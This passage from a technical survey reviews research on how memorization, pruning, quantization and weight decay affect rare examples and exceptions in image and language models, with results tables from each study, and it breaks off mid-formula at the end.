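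CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, however, which weakens the result. In a published NeurIPS review of *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), a reviewer objected that a truly rare training image should seldom have a match in the test set, and suspected that the effect came from near-identical pictures split between the training and test data. Feldman and Zhang agree that influences above 0.4 almost always come from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together. They replied that many of the weaker pairs show similar things in unrelated photographs, so memorization would still be useful without the duplicates, although the duplicates may exaggerate its importance in these datasets. Their reply is fairly convincing for ImageNet, where duplicates are less prominent.

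Another reviewer wanted a comparison with true leave-one-out scores. Feldman and Zhang answered that their method estimates the effect of removing one example from a random subset as a direct calculation would, but for all examples at once. This settles the question of noise, but the estimates still describe training on 70% of the data rather than all of it. The NeurIPS meta-review called the paper "suggestive, but not definitive" on the long-tail theory.

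### Images and classes that change under pruning

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, left the training data intact and removed weights. They trained 30 ImageNet networks without pruning and 30 more at each of several pruning levels. They pruned the smallest weights gradually during training, but pruned weights still received gradient updates, so they could return if they proved useful.

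Hooker and colleagues looked for the images that pruning affected most. For each test image, they compared the most common label from the 30 unpruned networks with the most common label from the 30 pruned networks. If the two labels differed, they called the image a pruning-identified exemplar. The method does not use the correct label, so some exemplars are images that the unpruned networks had already mislabeled. The researchers also tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy. In addition to pruning, they examined three kinds of quantization, applied after training to networks with 32-bit weights.

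| Change to the network | Overall accuracy | Classes with a disproportionate change, of 1,000 | Exemplars, of 50,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
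| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Pruning half the weights reduced overall accuracy by less than one point but changed accuracy disproportionately in 170 classes. Pruning 90% reduced overall accuracy by about four points and changed the most common predicted label for a tenth of the test set. Some classes improved relative to the average, but the average decline was far larger than the average gain, so most of the damage was in a relatively small group of classes.

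The smallest changes in the table may be mostly noise. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as changed if its p-value was 0.05 or less, and with 1,000 classes about 50 would pass by chance. The counts of 58 for 16-bit weights and 68 for 30% pruning are only slightly higher. Storing the weights with 16 bits barely affected accuracy but still produced 2,019 exemplars, probably because the model scores two labels almost equally on many images. The evidence of selective damage is much stronger at 70% and 90% pruning.

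Many of the exemplars were difficult for reasons other than rarity. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were exemplars. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the exemplars and 9% of the other images. They saw several objects in 59% of the exemplars and 40% of the others. They also found that 44% of the exemplars, compared with 9% of the others, required a choice between closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, switching the label from one to the other is hardly a loss of knowledge.

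The exemplars also became less ambiguous as pruning increased. Unpruned networks correctly labeled only 26% of the exemplars found at 30% pruning, but 40% of those found at 90%, so heavy pruning affected more images that the original networks could handle. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits labeled by attribute, the exemplars disproportionately showed people with uncommon attributes. This is more direct evidence of harm to rare cases than the ImageNet study gives, because difficulty and rarity are hard to separate in that study.

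Pruned networks also lost more accuracy on images unlike those they had trained on. At 90% pruning, accuracy on ordinary test images fell by about 5% of its original value. On images with added impulse noise (random specks), it fell from 42.2% to 25.3%, a relative loss of 40%. On images with altered brightness, the relative loss was about 8%. The relative loss was also larger than on ordinary images for photographs that other researchers had selected to fool image networks, but unpruned networks got fewer than 1% of those right, so there was little accuracy to lose.

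Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning, perhaps because a network tolerates less precise weights better than missing ones. They mainly compare 90% pruning, which disproportionately changed 637 classes, with fixed-point 8-bit quantization, which disproportionately changed 119. But the pruning lowered overall accuracy by 4.1 points, and the quantization lowered it by only 0.2. At 30% pruning, overall accuracy was the same as with quantization, and fewer classes changed disproportionately, 68 against 119. Quantization compares better on memory. Going from 32 to 8 bits removes 75% of the storage, while pruning a similar share of the weights, 70%, disproportionately changed 372 classes. Quantization thus seems to save more memory for a given amount of damage, but the figures don't show that its damage is more even at equal overall accuracy.

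The effect of pruning also depends on how much spare capacity a network has. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, 90% pruning reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 94.1%, and 216 of the 10,000 test images became exemplars. A network with far more weights than its task needs can apparently lose most of them before its predictions on unusual images change much. The same percentage of pruning could therefore be harmless in one model and damaging in another, and this applies to language models too.

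### Blocking memorization during training

A more direct intervention penalizes memorization itself. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give every training image a second, randomly chosen label that stays the same throughout training. For ImageNet they use 100,000 random labels, so about 13 unrelated photographs share each one. They attach an extra output layer, or head, to predict the random label from the network's internal features. Because the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the head can predict it only if those features still identify individual images.

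When the head is used only for measurement, it does not affect the rest of the network. Becker and colleagues found that it predicted about 70% of the random labels for an ImageNet vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), although the network was being trained only to classify the images. To use the head as a regularizer, they add a penalty that rises steeply as the head becomes confident of the correct random label. The penalty changes only the layers that produce the features. The head keeps learning to identify images, while those layers learn to remove the information it needs from the features.

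A strong enough regularizer reduced the head's accuracy to chance. On full ImageNet, the regularizer raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. The improvement disappeared when Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels after every pass through the data, which left the head nothing to learn, so the gain came from reducing memorization. On CIFAR-100, however, the regularizer reduced test accuracy even at low strengths, although the networks still fitted their training labels. This happened with two kinds of network, which suggests that the dataset was responsible.

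Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the training data cover each class. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, while CIFAR-100 has 500. With many examples, a network that cannot rely on individual images has to find features that the whole class shares. But when there are few examples, the features they share may be accidents of the sample, while a memorized image can still resemble a new one. Consistent with this explanation, the regularizer improved ImageNet accuracy only when the networks trained on a large fraction of the data. Near-duplicates explain part of the loss on CIFAR-100, since the loss was smaller when new images replaced the duplicates in the test set.

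The gain on ImageNet need not conflict with the 3.4 points that Feldman and Zhang lost by deleting memorized photographs. One reason is that the regularizer acted only on the final layer's features. Memorization fell there and in the layers just before it, but heads attached to layers 2 to 6 predicted more random labels than before. When Becker and colleagues applied the regularizer at all 12 layers, random-label accuracy fell throughout the network and the improvement in test accuracy vanished. Some memorization remained even at the final layer, where a new head trained on the frozen network recovered about 15% of the random labels, far less than 70% but far more than chance. The network with higher ImageNet accuracy had therefore moved some of its memorization to earlier layers.

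The two experiments also measure different things. Across the CIFAR-100 training images, Feldman and Zhang's scores and the random-label accuracies had a correlation of only 0.08. Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman's score measures whether a network can predict an image's label from the other images, and that it misses a memorized image with a close twin. That is a fair criticism if the score is meant to measure everything a network stores, but predictability is what matters for judging what a network loses under simplicity pressure, as it is in Feldman's theorem. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) also found no correlation on CIFAR-100 between memorization scores and three common ways of ranking how important or difficult a training example is. A developer who tried to protect rare examples by ranking them would therefore protect different ones depending on the measure.

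The most relevant result for rare cases comes from ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet in which some classes deliberately have few training images while the test set stays the same. Becker and colleagues trained one vision transformer without the regularizer and one with it, at ten times the strength that had worked best on full ImageNet. The regularizer blocked memorization, and the network trained with it failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Its accuracy improved on some larger classes but not on others.

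Here entire classes were rare, whereas Feldman's theorem concerns rare kinds of example that may lie within a common class. The loss also extended well beyond singletons. The photographs in a class of 50 share some features, but the network could not use them under this much pressure. Becker and colleagues report this comparison for only one penalty strength, so the threshold of 80 is specific to their setup, and a weaker penalty might have spared smaller classes.

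The loss was easy to see because ImageNet's test set has the same number of images for every class. If the test images had followed the training frequencies, the classes that the network failed to learn would have had little effect on average accuracy, and gains in the common classes could have kept it level or even raised it.

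## Weight decay and exceptions in arithmetic and image networks

The regularizer that Becker and colleagues tested on ImageNet-LT penalizes memorization directly, but weight decay shrinks all weights alike, so its effect on exceptions is less obvious. The clearest evidence comes from small artificial tasks in which the experimenters know which training examples break the rule. In these tasks, weight decay removes memorized exceptions and often improves accuracy, mainly because the exceptions are errors that the experimenters inserted.

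### Wrong labels in modular arithmetic

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 97. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 9,409 possible pairs. In the main experiment, the networks trained on half of the pairs (about 4,700), and 35% of these training pairs (about 1,650) had random labels. The test pairs all had correct labels.

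| Weight decay | Accuracy on the training labels | Accuracy on new pairs | What happened to the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | The network memorized them |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | The network memorized some of them |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | The network memorized none of them |
| 20 | Chance | Chance | The network lost both the wrong labels and the rule |

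At a weight decay of 15, the network gave the correct sum even for pairs whose training label was wrong. Each of the 2,000 training steps used the whole training set, so the network was trained on every wrong label 2,000 times. This repetition did not help it memorize the exceptions, because the examples that followed the rule were repeated just as often.

The learning rate was 0.01, so a decay of 15 removed 15% of every weight at each step. That is about 5,000 times the rate in the earlier language-model example, so the decay values for the two kinds of network are not comparable. At a decay of 20, the network first learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank toward zero. Doshi and colleagues saw this collapse only in networks with certain activation functions, such as the squaring function they used here, and with optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient. Accuracy on new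 pairs looked perfect over a range of decay values strong enough to remove the exceptions but too weak to destroy the rule.

With regularization, the network typically reached high accuracy on new pairs and on the training labels, including the incorrect ones. Its training accuracy then dropped suddenly to the share of labels that were correct, because it no longer fit the incorrect ones. A model may therefore handle an exception well partway through training and lose it by the end.

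Doshi and colleagues also located the neurons that stored the exceptions. Neurons that implement modular addition have periodic weights, which rise and fall like a wave, while the other neurons have irregular weights. The researchers deleted neurons one by one from a network trained without weight decay. When they started with the least periodic neurons, accuracy on the wrong labels fell and accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Deleting the most periodic neurons first had the opposite effect. In networks trained with strong decay, almost all the neurons were periodic, leaving almost none to store exceptions.

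### Why the rule survives

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation based on the size of the weights. They were studying grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later begins to answer new cases correctly. They call an internal mechanism that produces answers a circuit. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits (the scores that a network turns into probabilities) from small weights. Training minimizes

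average loss + (α/2) · P²

where P is the overall size, or norm, of the weights and α is the strength of the decay. A circuit that implements addition needs no extra weight when the training set grows, because it already gives the right answer for the new examples. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for nearly every example. Above some critical number of examples, the rule therefore takes less weight than memorization, and decay favors it.

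Varma and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained to do addition modulo 113. They measured memorization alone by training networks on completely random labels. To measure the rule alone, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the known addition mechanism. For logits of a given size, the parameter norm of the memorizing networks grew with the number of examples, while that of the rule-based networks stayed flat. Results varied a lot between random starting points. They also continued training networks that had learned addition on small subsets of the data. Below a critical subset size, accuracy on new pairs collapsed, and this size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

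This seems to conflict with the results of Doshi and colleagues, in which the strength of the decay determined how many exceptions survived. But Varma and colleagues were comparing two circuits that both fit every training label, so any amount of decay was enough to favor the more efficient one. With exceptions, the rule gives the wrong answer, and dropping the memorized label increases the loss. If storing one exception reduces the loss on that example by ΔL and increases the squared norm by Δ(P²), then in a training set of D examples it is worthwhile only when

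ΔL / D > (α/2) · Δ(P²)

Doubling α doubles how much the loss on an exception must fall to justify the weights used to store it. Doubling the dataset with ordinary examples has the same effect, because the loss is an average and each exception's share of it halves. The break-even point therefore depends on an exception's share of the data, rather than on how many times it occurs, as under the description-length rule. A developer who adds ordinary data without reducing α increases the pressure on exceptions.

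Varma and colleagues measured memorization on labels that were all random, so applying circuit efficiency to wrong labels is an inference. They also acknowledge that grokking can occur without weight decay, so weight decay cannot fully explain it. Their theory works best when there is only one efficient rule and one inefficient way of memorizing, but they expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies.

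### Valid exceptions look like wrong labels

Dropping the wrong labels could not reduce test accuracy in the arithmetic experiments, because the test pairs contained no exceptions. If the 1,650 wrong labels had been valid exceptions, like the past tense "went" among verbs that take "-ed", the network with a decay of 15 would have been wrong about 35% of the cases it had trained on, yet still scored near 100% on new pairs. Weight decay depends only on how large the weights are and how strongly the training data support them, so it treats a valid exception the same as a mistake. In a model that generally helps, it can likewise remove valid refusals, which are exceptions to the general pattern.

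Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, make the equivalence between exceptions and label noise exact. A hidden rule labels most of the training inputs +1 or −1, and the remaining fraction ε are "facts" with random labels. The training data are the same as if the rule had produced every label and noise had then flipped a fraction ε/2 of them. If 20% of the examples are facts, 10% of the labels contradict the rule. Only the evaluation differs, because a good model must recall the facts as well as apply the rule to new inputs.

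In a linear model, recall of the facts got steadily worse as the penalty on the weights increased, while the rule was most accurate at an intermediate penalty. No setting gave good results on both. Kernel methods, which base each prediction on the input's similarity to the training examples, did better. For a kernel method trained with squared error, the penalty that gives the best accuracy on new inputs is

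λ_best = max{ μ₁² · (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆², 0 }

Here μ₁ measures how strongly the kernel responds to the linear pattern that the rule follows, and μ⋆ measures its capacity to fit individual labels. For the kernel corresponding to a very wide network of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs), μ₁² is 0.25 and μ⋆² is about 0.09. The penalty that gives the best accuracy on new cases is then 0.14 when 10% of the examples are facts and 0.27 when 20% are, so a developer who tuned for that accuracy would nearly double the penalty when the number of facts to store doubled.

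The formula also shows that the trade-off disappears when μ⋆² is exactly large enough to bring the best penalty down to zero. The model then recalls every fact and applies the rule as accurately as any kernel method of this type trained with squared error. Farné and colleagues then ran a version with photographs, using correct labels for cats and dogs and random labels for cars. The trade-off persisted for fixed kernels but was much weaker in deeper networks, which learn their own features. Results from linear models therefore probably overstate the conflict between rules and exceptions in modern networks.

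### Width and training time

Larger networks can keep exceptions under stronger weight decay. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, repeated the wrong-label experiment with networks of 17 to 4,097 hidden neurons. The stronger the decay, the wider a network had to be to fit all the wrong labels. Networks below that width often gave the true answer for mislabeled pairs, as in the earlier work. Liu and Lu note that a larger network can separate examples by wider margins with the same total weight, which would mean that each exception takes less weight to store.

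Liu and Lu's results also suggest that networks don't always keep rules and exceptions in separate neurons. Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, they could recover nearly perfect addition from a network by keeping only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights. Deleting whole neurons worked much less well, because the rule was spread across the network and mixed with the memorized labels. To pick out the waves that carry the rule, they had to know in advance how networks do modular addition, and nobody has comparable knowledge of most language model behavior.

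How long training lasts also matters. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports a test in which a small GPT-style model learned a parity rule at weight decays from 0 to 1. The model learned the rule quickly at most settings, but memorization came much later at decays of 0.3 and 1. Very strong decay also made the rule less stable. If training stops before the delayed memorization happens, the result is the same as if decay had prevented it.

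Even without weight decay, networks can temporarily lose much of what they have learned about an exception. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained networks on a sine curve with one short stretch shifted upward by 0.8. When only 2.5% of the training points, about six of 256, came from that stretch, the networks first learned more than 0.5 of the shift, then lost about 0.5 before recovering. When 40% of the points came from it, there was almost no such loss. The loss was also nearly absent for one of the four curves tested, so rarity is not its only cause. Anyone who measures rare behavior at a single checkpoint could mistake a temporary loss for a permanent one, or miss a later loss.

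### Images seen once

In the digit-sum experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the exceptions were valid and the test required them. Their theory shows how a model can learn something useful from a single example. Each input contains a few features, some common and some rare, and its label is the sum of the features' values plus noise. Most examples contain at most one rare feature. The many examples with only common features determine the common values, and subtracting those values from the label of an example with one rare feature gives an estimate of the rare feature's value. If the common features are worth 2 and 3 and the label is 9, the rare feature is worth about 4. On a new combination of features, each rare feature learned this way adds roughly σ², the variance of the label noise, to the expected squared error.

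The proof is for a linear model that fits the data with the smallest possible weights, without weight decay. A short calculation shows what decay would add. Suppose that the model already knows the common values, and that a rare feature with true value r appears k times. Minimizing half the summed squared error plus (c/2)·β², where β is the learned value and c is the strength of the penalty, gives

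β = r · k / (k + c)

This shrinks rare values more than common ones but never quite erases them. The result changes if β is the product of two weights, a and b, as in a simple two-layer network. The penalty is then (c/2)(a² + b²). For any given β it is smallest when a and b are equally large, which makes it c·|β|. For positive r, the best value becomes

β = r − c/k if k > c/r, and 0 otherwise

For a feature with a true value of 4, the two formulas give these learned values:

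| Times seen | One layer, c = 2 | One layer, c = 10 | Two layers, c = 2 | Two layers, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 3.92 | 3.64 | 3.98 | 3.90 |

With two layers and strong decay, the model loses a feature that appears once in training but keeps nearly all the value of one that appears 100 times. The cutoff, c/r, rises in proportion to the penalty, as does the break-even number for description length. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows how a penalty that shrinks every weight by the same fraction can erase some features and hardly affect others.

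The networks trained on 32,000 sets of three images and had to add up the values of the images in each set. Ten characters, with values from 0 to 9, appeared only once in training, and each test set of three images contained two of them. Three of the networks processed each image separately. "Sum" then added the three results, while "Linear" and "2-layer" combined them with a small trained network. The fourth, "Cross-channel", mixed the images from its first layer onward.

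| Network | Test loss, decay 0 | Test loss, decay 0.5 | Training loss, decay 0 | Training loss, decay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.176 | 2.874 | 0.0004 | 0.0245 |
| Linear | 0.166 | 1.554 | 0.0004 | 0.0505 |
| 2-layer | 0.135 | 0.645 | 0.0010 | 0.0264 |
| Cross-channel | 22.967 | 23.651 | 0.0023 | 0.0375 |

If the loss is the squared error, as in the theory, the same weight decay raised the typical error of the Sum network from about 0.4 to 1.7, but that of the 2-layer network only from about 0.4 to 0.8. Cross-channel failed with or without decay.

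A developer would have had little warning from the training loss. At most ten of the 32,000 training sets contained a character, so being off by 3 on all of them would add only about 0.003 to the average squared error. The training loss actually rose by more than that, so decay also made the networks less accurate on ordinary digits. This lower accuracy may account for some of the higher test loss, but probably not much, since the training loss remained so small.

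Zhou and colleagues compared only two settings, no decay and a strong decay of 0.5. They found that strong decay can remove knowledge gained from a single example, but they did not test how much decay this takes, and a milder setting might have done no harm.

### Unbalanced classes

Weight decay can also help with rare cases. The best evidence comes from image datasets in which some classes have far more examples than others. Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* that networks trained on such data develop larger final-layer weights for the common classes, which biases predictions toward them. Weight decay penalizes large weights most, so it should reduce the imbalance.

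The researchers tuned the weight decay strength on ImageNet-LT, on CIFAR100-LT, which removes examples from some CIFAR-100 classes in the same way, and on iNaturalist, a set of species photographs with naturally unequal class sizes. All classes count equally in the test accuracy. In a second stage, they retrained only the final layer, with weight decay and a loss that gives more weight to examples from rare classes.

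| Dataset and training | Classes with over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100-LT, no decay | 64.1% | 35.8% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR100-LT, tuned decay | 76.9% | 44.3% | 12.2% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR100-LT, with second stage | 72.8% | 49.7% | 31.8% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet-LT, no decay | 55.3% | 31.4% | 12.5% | 38.0% |
| ImageNet-LT, tuned decay | 68.5% | 42.4% | 14.2% | 48.6% |
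| ImageNet-LT, with second stage | 62.0% | 49.7% | 41.0% | 53.3% |
| iNaturalist, no decay | 54.7% | 46.0% | 43.9% | 46.1% |
| iNaturalist, tuned decay | 74.5% | 66.5% | 61.5% | 65.4% |
| iNaturalist, with second stage | 71.0% | 70.3% | 69.4% | 70.0% |

Tuned weight decay improved every group, but on CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT the rarest classes gained less than 2 points while the common classes gained about 13. Decay alone helped the rarest classes a great deal only on iNaturalist, and large gains for them on the other two datasets required the second stage. Decay was still important in that stage, since retraining the final layer on CIFAR100-LT with the reweighted loss but without decay brought the rarest classes to only 13.6%.

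For CIFAR100-LT and iNaturalist, Alshammari and colleagues chose the weight decay using the same images on which they reported accuracy, which probably exaggerates the gains slightly. ImageNet-LT had a separate test set and showed a similar pattern, so this overlap can't explain most of the improvement.

Hasegawa and Sato (2023), in *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, investigated why weight balancing works. Without decay, a network's features for images of different classes tend to point in similar directions, which makes the classes hard to separate. Decay reduced this similarity. On the CIFAR100-LT training images, a measure comparing the spread between classes with the spread within them rose from 128 to about 28,700. Decay also gave the rare classes larger features. In the second stage, decay and the reweighted loss together gave these classes larger final-layer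 weights, which offset the bias toward common classes.

Other results on unbalanced classes are less encouraging. Hasegawa and Sato report that in 2021 Fang and colleagues identified minority collapse, where a network's features for different rare classes converge in the same direction and the network can no longer tell those classes apart. But Hasegawa and Sato also cite a 2022 finding by Thrampoulidis and colleagues that suitable regularization, including weight decay, prevents the collapse. Also in 2022, Balestriero and colleagues reported that the effects of regularization depend on the class, and that a setting chosen for the best average accuracy can sharply reduce accuracy on some classes.

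These findings are compatible if the effect of weight decay depends on its strength. With too little decay, the weights for common classes grow so large that the network labels many rare images as common ones. Moderate decay limits those weights and makes the features easier to separate. Stronger decay also shrinks the weights that a rare class needs, which have the fewest training examples to counteract the shrinkage. The weight-balancing experiments directly support the claims about too little and moderate decay. The claim about stronger decay is consistent with the two-layer calculation and the digit-sum results, but Alshammari and colleagues selected the decay that gave the best overall accuracy, so their figures don't show at what strength accuracy on the rarest classes would start to fall. They did find that larger datasets needed less decay, as expected if each example's share of the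 loss shrinks while the penalty stays the same.

A rare class also differs from an exception to a rule. A network can recognize a rare bird species partly through features it learned from common birds, so better features help with both. A wrong label in modular arithmetic doesn't fit the pattern of the other examples, and the better the network learns addition, the more strongly it predicts the correct answer instead. The gains from weight balancing are therefore good evidence that moderate decay can help with rare cases that share features with common ones, but they are little evidence of how it affects isolated exceptions.

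## Weight decay in language models

In the modular arithmetic experiments, strong weight decay removed exceptions that the networks had trained on 2,000 times. Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once, so how much of a rare fact they retain depends partly on how long they train without another example of it.

### How an update fades

Each step of AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − γλ, and with it whatever earlier examples added to that weight. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, pointed out that the weights are therefore a moving average of past updates in which the oldest count least. At a constant learning rate, the share of an update that remains after T steps is

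(1 − γλ)^T ≈ e^(−γλT)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the default decay of 0.1, weight decay alone shrinks a weight to about 5% of its original value after 100,000 steps. A decay of 1.0 shrinks it to about one part in ten trillion.

An example that comes back renews its update. Suppose that one kind of example appears every k steps and adds an update of the same size each time. Just before its next appearance, the remains of all its earlier updates add up to 1/(e^(γλk) − 1) times a single update:

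| Steps between appearances | Decay 0.1 | Decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.8 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | Practically 0 |

In this calculation, increasing decay tenfold has the same effect as making every example ten times rarer. In real training, decay does less damage to common material than it does in this calculation. When decay weakens something the model uses often, the model's errors grow, the next updates get larger, and the weights settle at a level that still works. A kind of example that does not return for 100,000 steps gets no such correction during that time.

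Developers normally lower the learning rate as training goes on, which also slows the decay. Early updates are large but have a long time to fade, while the last ones are tiny but hardly fade. *Straight to Zero* (2025) therefore points out that the learning rate and decay at any one moment do not determine how much an update contributes to the finished model.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured the result by rerunning finished models on their own training batches in the original order. The models had between 111 million and 3.9 billion parameters. On forgotten early batches, they did about as well as on text they had never seen. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, they did best on batches from somewhat before the end. How performance varied across the batches depended mainly on 1/(γλT),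 where T is the total number of steps. This is the fraction of the run an update takes to fade to about 37% of its size. In the example above, it is 0.33 at the default decay and 0.033 at a decay of 1.0. When this fraction was smaller, the models did best on later batches.

When an example appears in training therefore matters, as well as how often. Bergsma and colleagues inserted the same code-heavy text into a different tenth of training in each of ten runs, and the models learned most from it where the curve was lowest. Examples that come too late can have little effect. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems at the end of pretraining and saw no gain on the matching test, although a smaller Llama 3 model had gained a lot. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that this last phase lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero.

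### Forgotten benchmark questions

The formula describes weights, but a model's behavior might outlast the updates that produced it or disappear sooner. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by adding questions from seven standard benchmarks to the pretraining data of small language models. They held back another 10,000 questions for comparison. The accuracy gap between the inserted and held-back questions is close to an average memorization score, except that it measures the effect of removing all copies of a question.

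They first scattered the copies throughout training runs of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, following a widely used scaling law. A model with 124 million parameters correctly answered 42% of the held-back questions, 48% of those it had seen four times and 96% of those it had seen 144 times. A model with 1.6 billion parameters gained more from four copies, correctly answering 68% of the questions it had seen four times and 52% of the held-back ones.

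To track forgetting, Bordt and colleagues then gave the smaller model all the questions in one early stretch of training and continued with text without them. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on the inserted questions. After 12.5 billion, it had no advantage, even on questions it had seen 144 times.

The researchers isolated the effect of decay by continuing training from the same point at four decay strengths. Stronger decay made the model forget much faster. They tracked forgetting over 120 steps at the strongest setting and 62,500 at the weakest, the default of 0.1. At every setting, the model lost its advantage sooner than one would predict from how fast the updates faded. The model also forgot without any weight decay, because new text overwrites old knowledge. When the researchers replaced the new text with repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens,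 forgetting leveled off before it was complete. Decay therefore speeds up forgetting that would happen anyway, and the 5% in the earlier calculation probably overstates what the model retains.

Larger models also forget, but more slowly. Training OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on four copies of each question raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. Another 25,000 training steps removed 87% of that gain. A version with about a sixth as many parameters followed nearly the same forgetting curve over only about a sixth as many tokens. From the published learning rates, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training by the end. For the largest Llama 3 model, they estimate 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1.

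The model "forgot" the inserted questions only in the sense that it answered them no better than similar ones it had never seen, so it lost only what it could not work out from the rest of its training. That does no harm if a general pattern covers the case, but an exception cannot be worked out from a general pattern. Bordt and colleagues warn that random strings and other unique information may behave differently from benchmark questions. They also found that the model retained questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, even compared with placing most of them near the end. A developer with a few examples of an important rare case would probably do well to space them out.

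### Rare passages that survive

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that the rarest memories did not always suffer most, which suggests that fading updates are not the only cause. They studied Pythia, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints, and counted a passage as memorized if the finished model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. For each model, they compared 32 memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data with 32 that occurred five times or fewer.

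They split the change in a passage's loss at each step into a part due to weight decay and parts due to the training examples. For a small step, the part due to decay is approximately

change in loss ≈ −γλ · (g · θ)

where g is the gradient of the loss on that passage and θ is the weights. Decay raises the loss only if g · θ is negative, meaning that larger weights would have helped. If g and θ are at right angles, shrinking all the weights slightly makes almost no difference to the passage, even though it shrinks the original update.

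In the 1-billion-parameter model, both decay and other training data kept eroding the model's memory of often-repeated passages, mainly in the lowest layers. Its memory of rare passages eroded much less, and the effect of decay on them was close to zero in the second half of training. Eichin and colleagues conclude that frequent passages must be repeated to repair this damage, while rare ones depend on weights that other updates hardly change. The erosion was weaker in larger models. In the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, decay slightly favored memorized passages on average.

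This shows that a rare memory can be durable, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens. The researchers chose rare passages that the finished models could recite, so a passage that a model learned halfway through training and then lost would not have been in the memorized group. The method also relies on simulated updates at saved checkpoints, because Pythia's developers did not release the optimizer's internal state. The experiment tested recitation rather than knowledge of facts.

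### Confidence in rare tokens

In an earlier experiment that compared rare and common tokens directly, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024, *The Fair Language Model Paradox*) trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews at different strengths of weight decay. They calculated the loss in two ways. The first was the usual average over every token in the text, which common words dominate. The second averaged the loss for each distinct token and then averaged those results, so a word piece that occurs twice counts as much as "the".

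| Weight decay | Average loss | Loss averaged over token types | Per-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

When weight decay was raised from 0 to 1.0, the average loss rose by a third, and the loss averaged over token types more than doubled. The models still ranked the right token first almost every time, but gave it a lower probability. A loss of 0.066 corresponds to a typical probability of about 94% for the right token, and a loss of 0.163 to about 85%. The drop makes little difference if the model always outputs its top-ranked token, but it matters more if the model samples from its probabilities, as chatbots often do. Because the right token's lead is smaller, it could also be more likely to lose first place if someone later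 compresses the model.

Pinto and colleagues say that damage to rare tokens goes unnoticed because developers watch the average loss. This is a fair description of the moderate settings. At a decay of 0.5, the average loss had risen by only 0.005, while the loss averaged over token types had risen by 0.024. But at the default of 0.1, both changes were very small, so these figures are not evidence that ordinary decay does much harm to rare tokens.

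They also give a theoretical reason for the pattern, based on an idealized model in which each occurrence of a token has its own adjustable features and the penalty applies to both these features and the final layer's weights. If a token type occurs n times among N tokens, learning it reduces the average loss in proportion to n/N. The cheapest way to learn it costs an amount proportional to λ√n. The model therefore ignores the token altogether unless √n is larger than about λN, which means that n must exceed

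λ²N²

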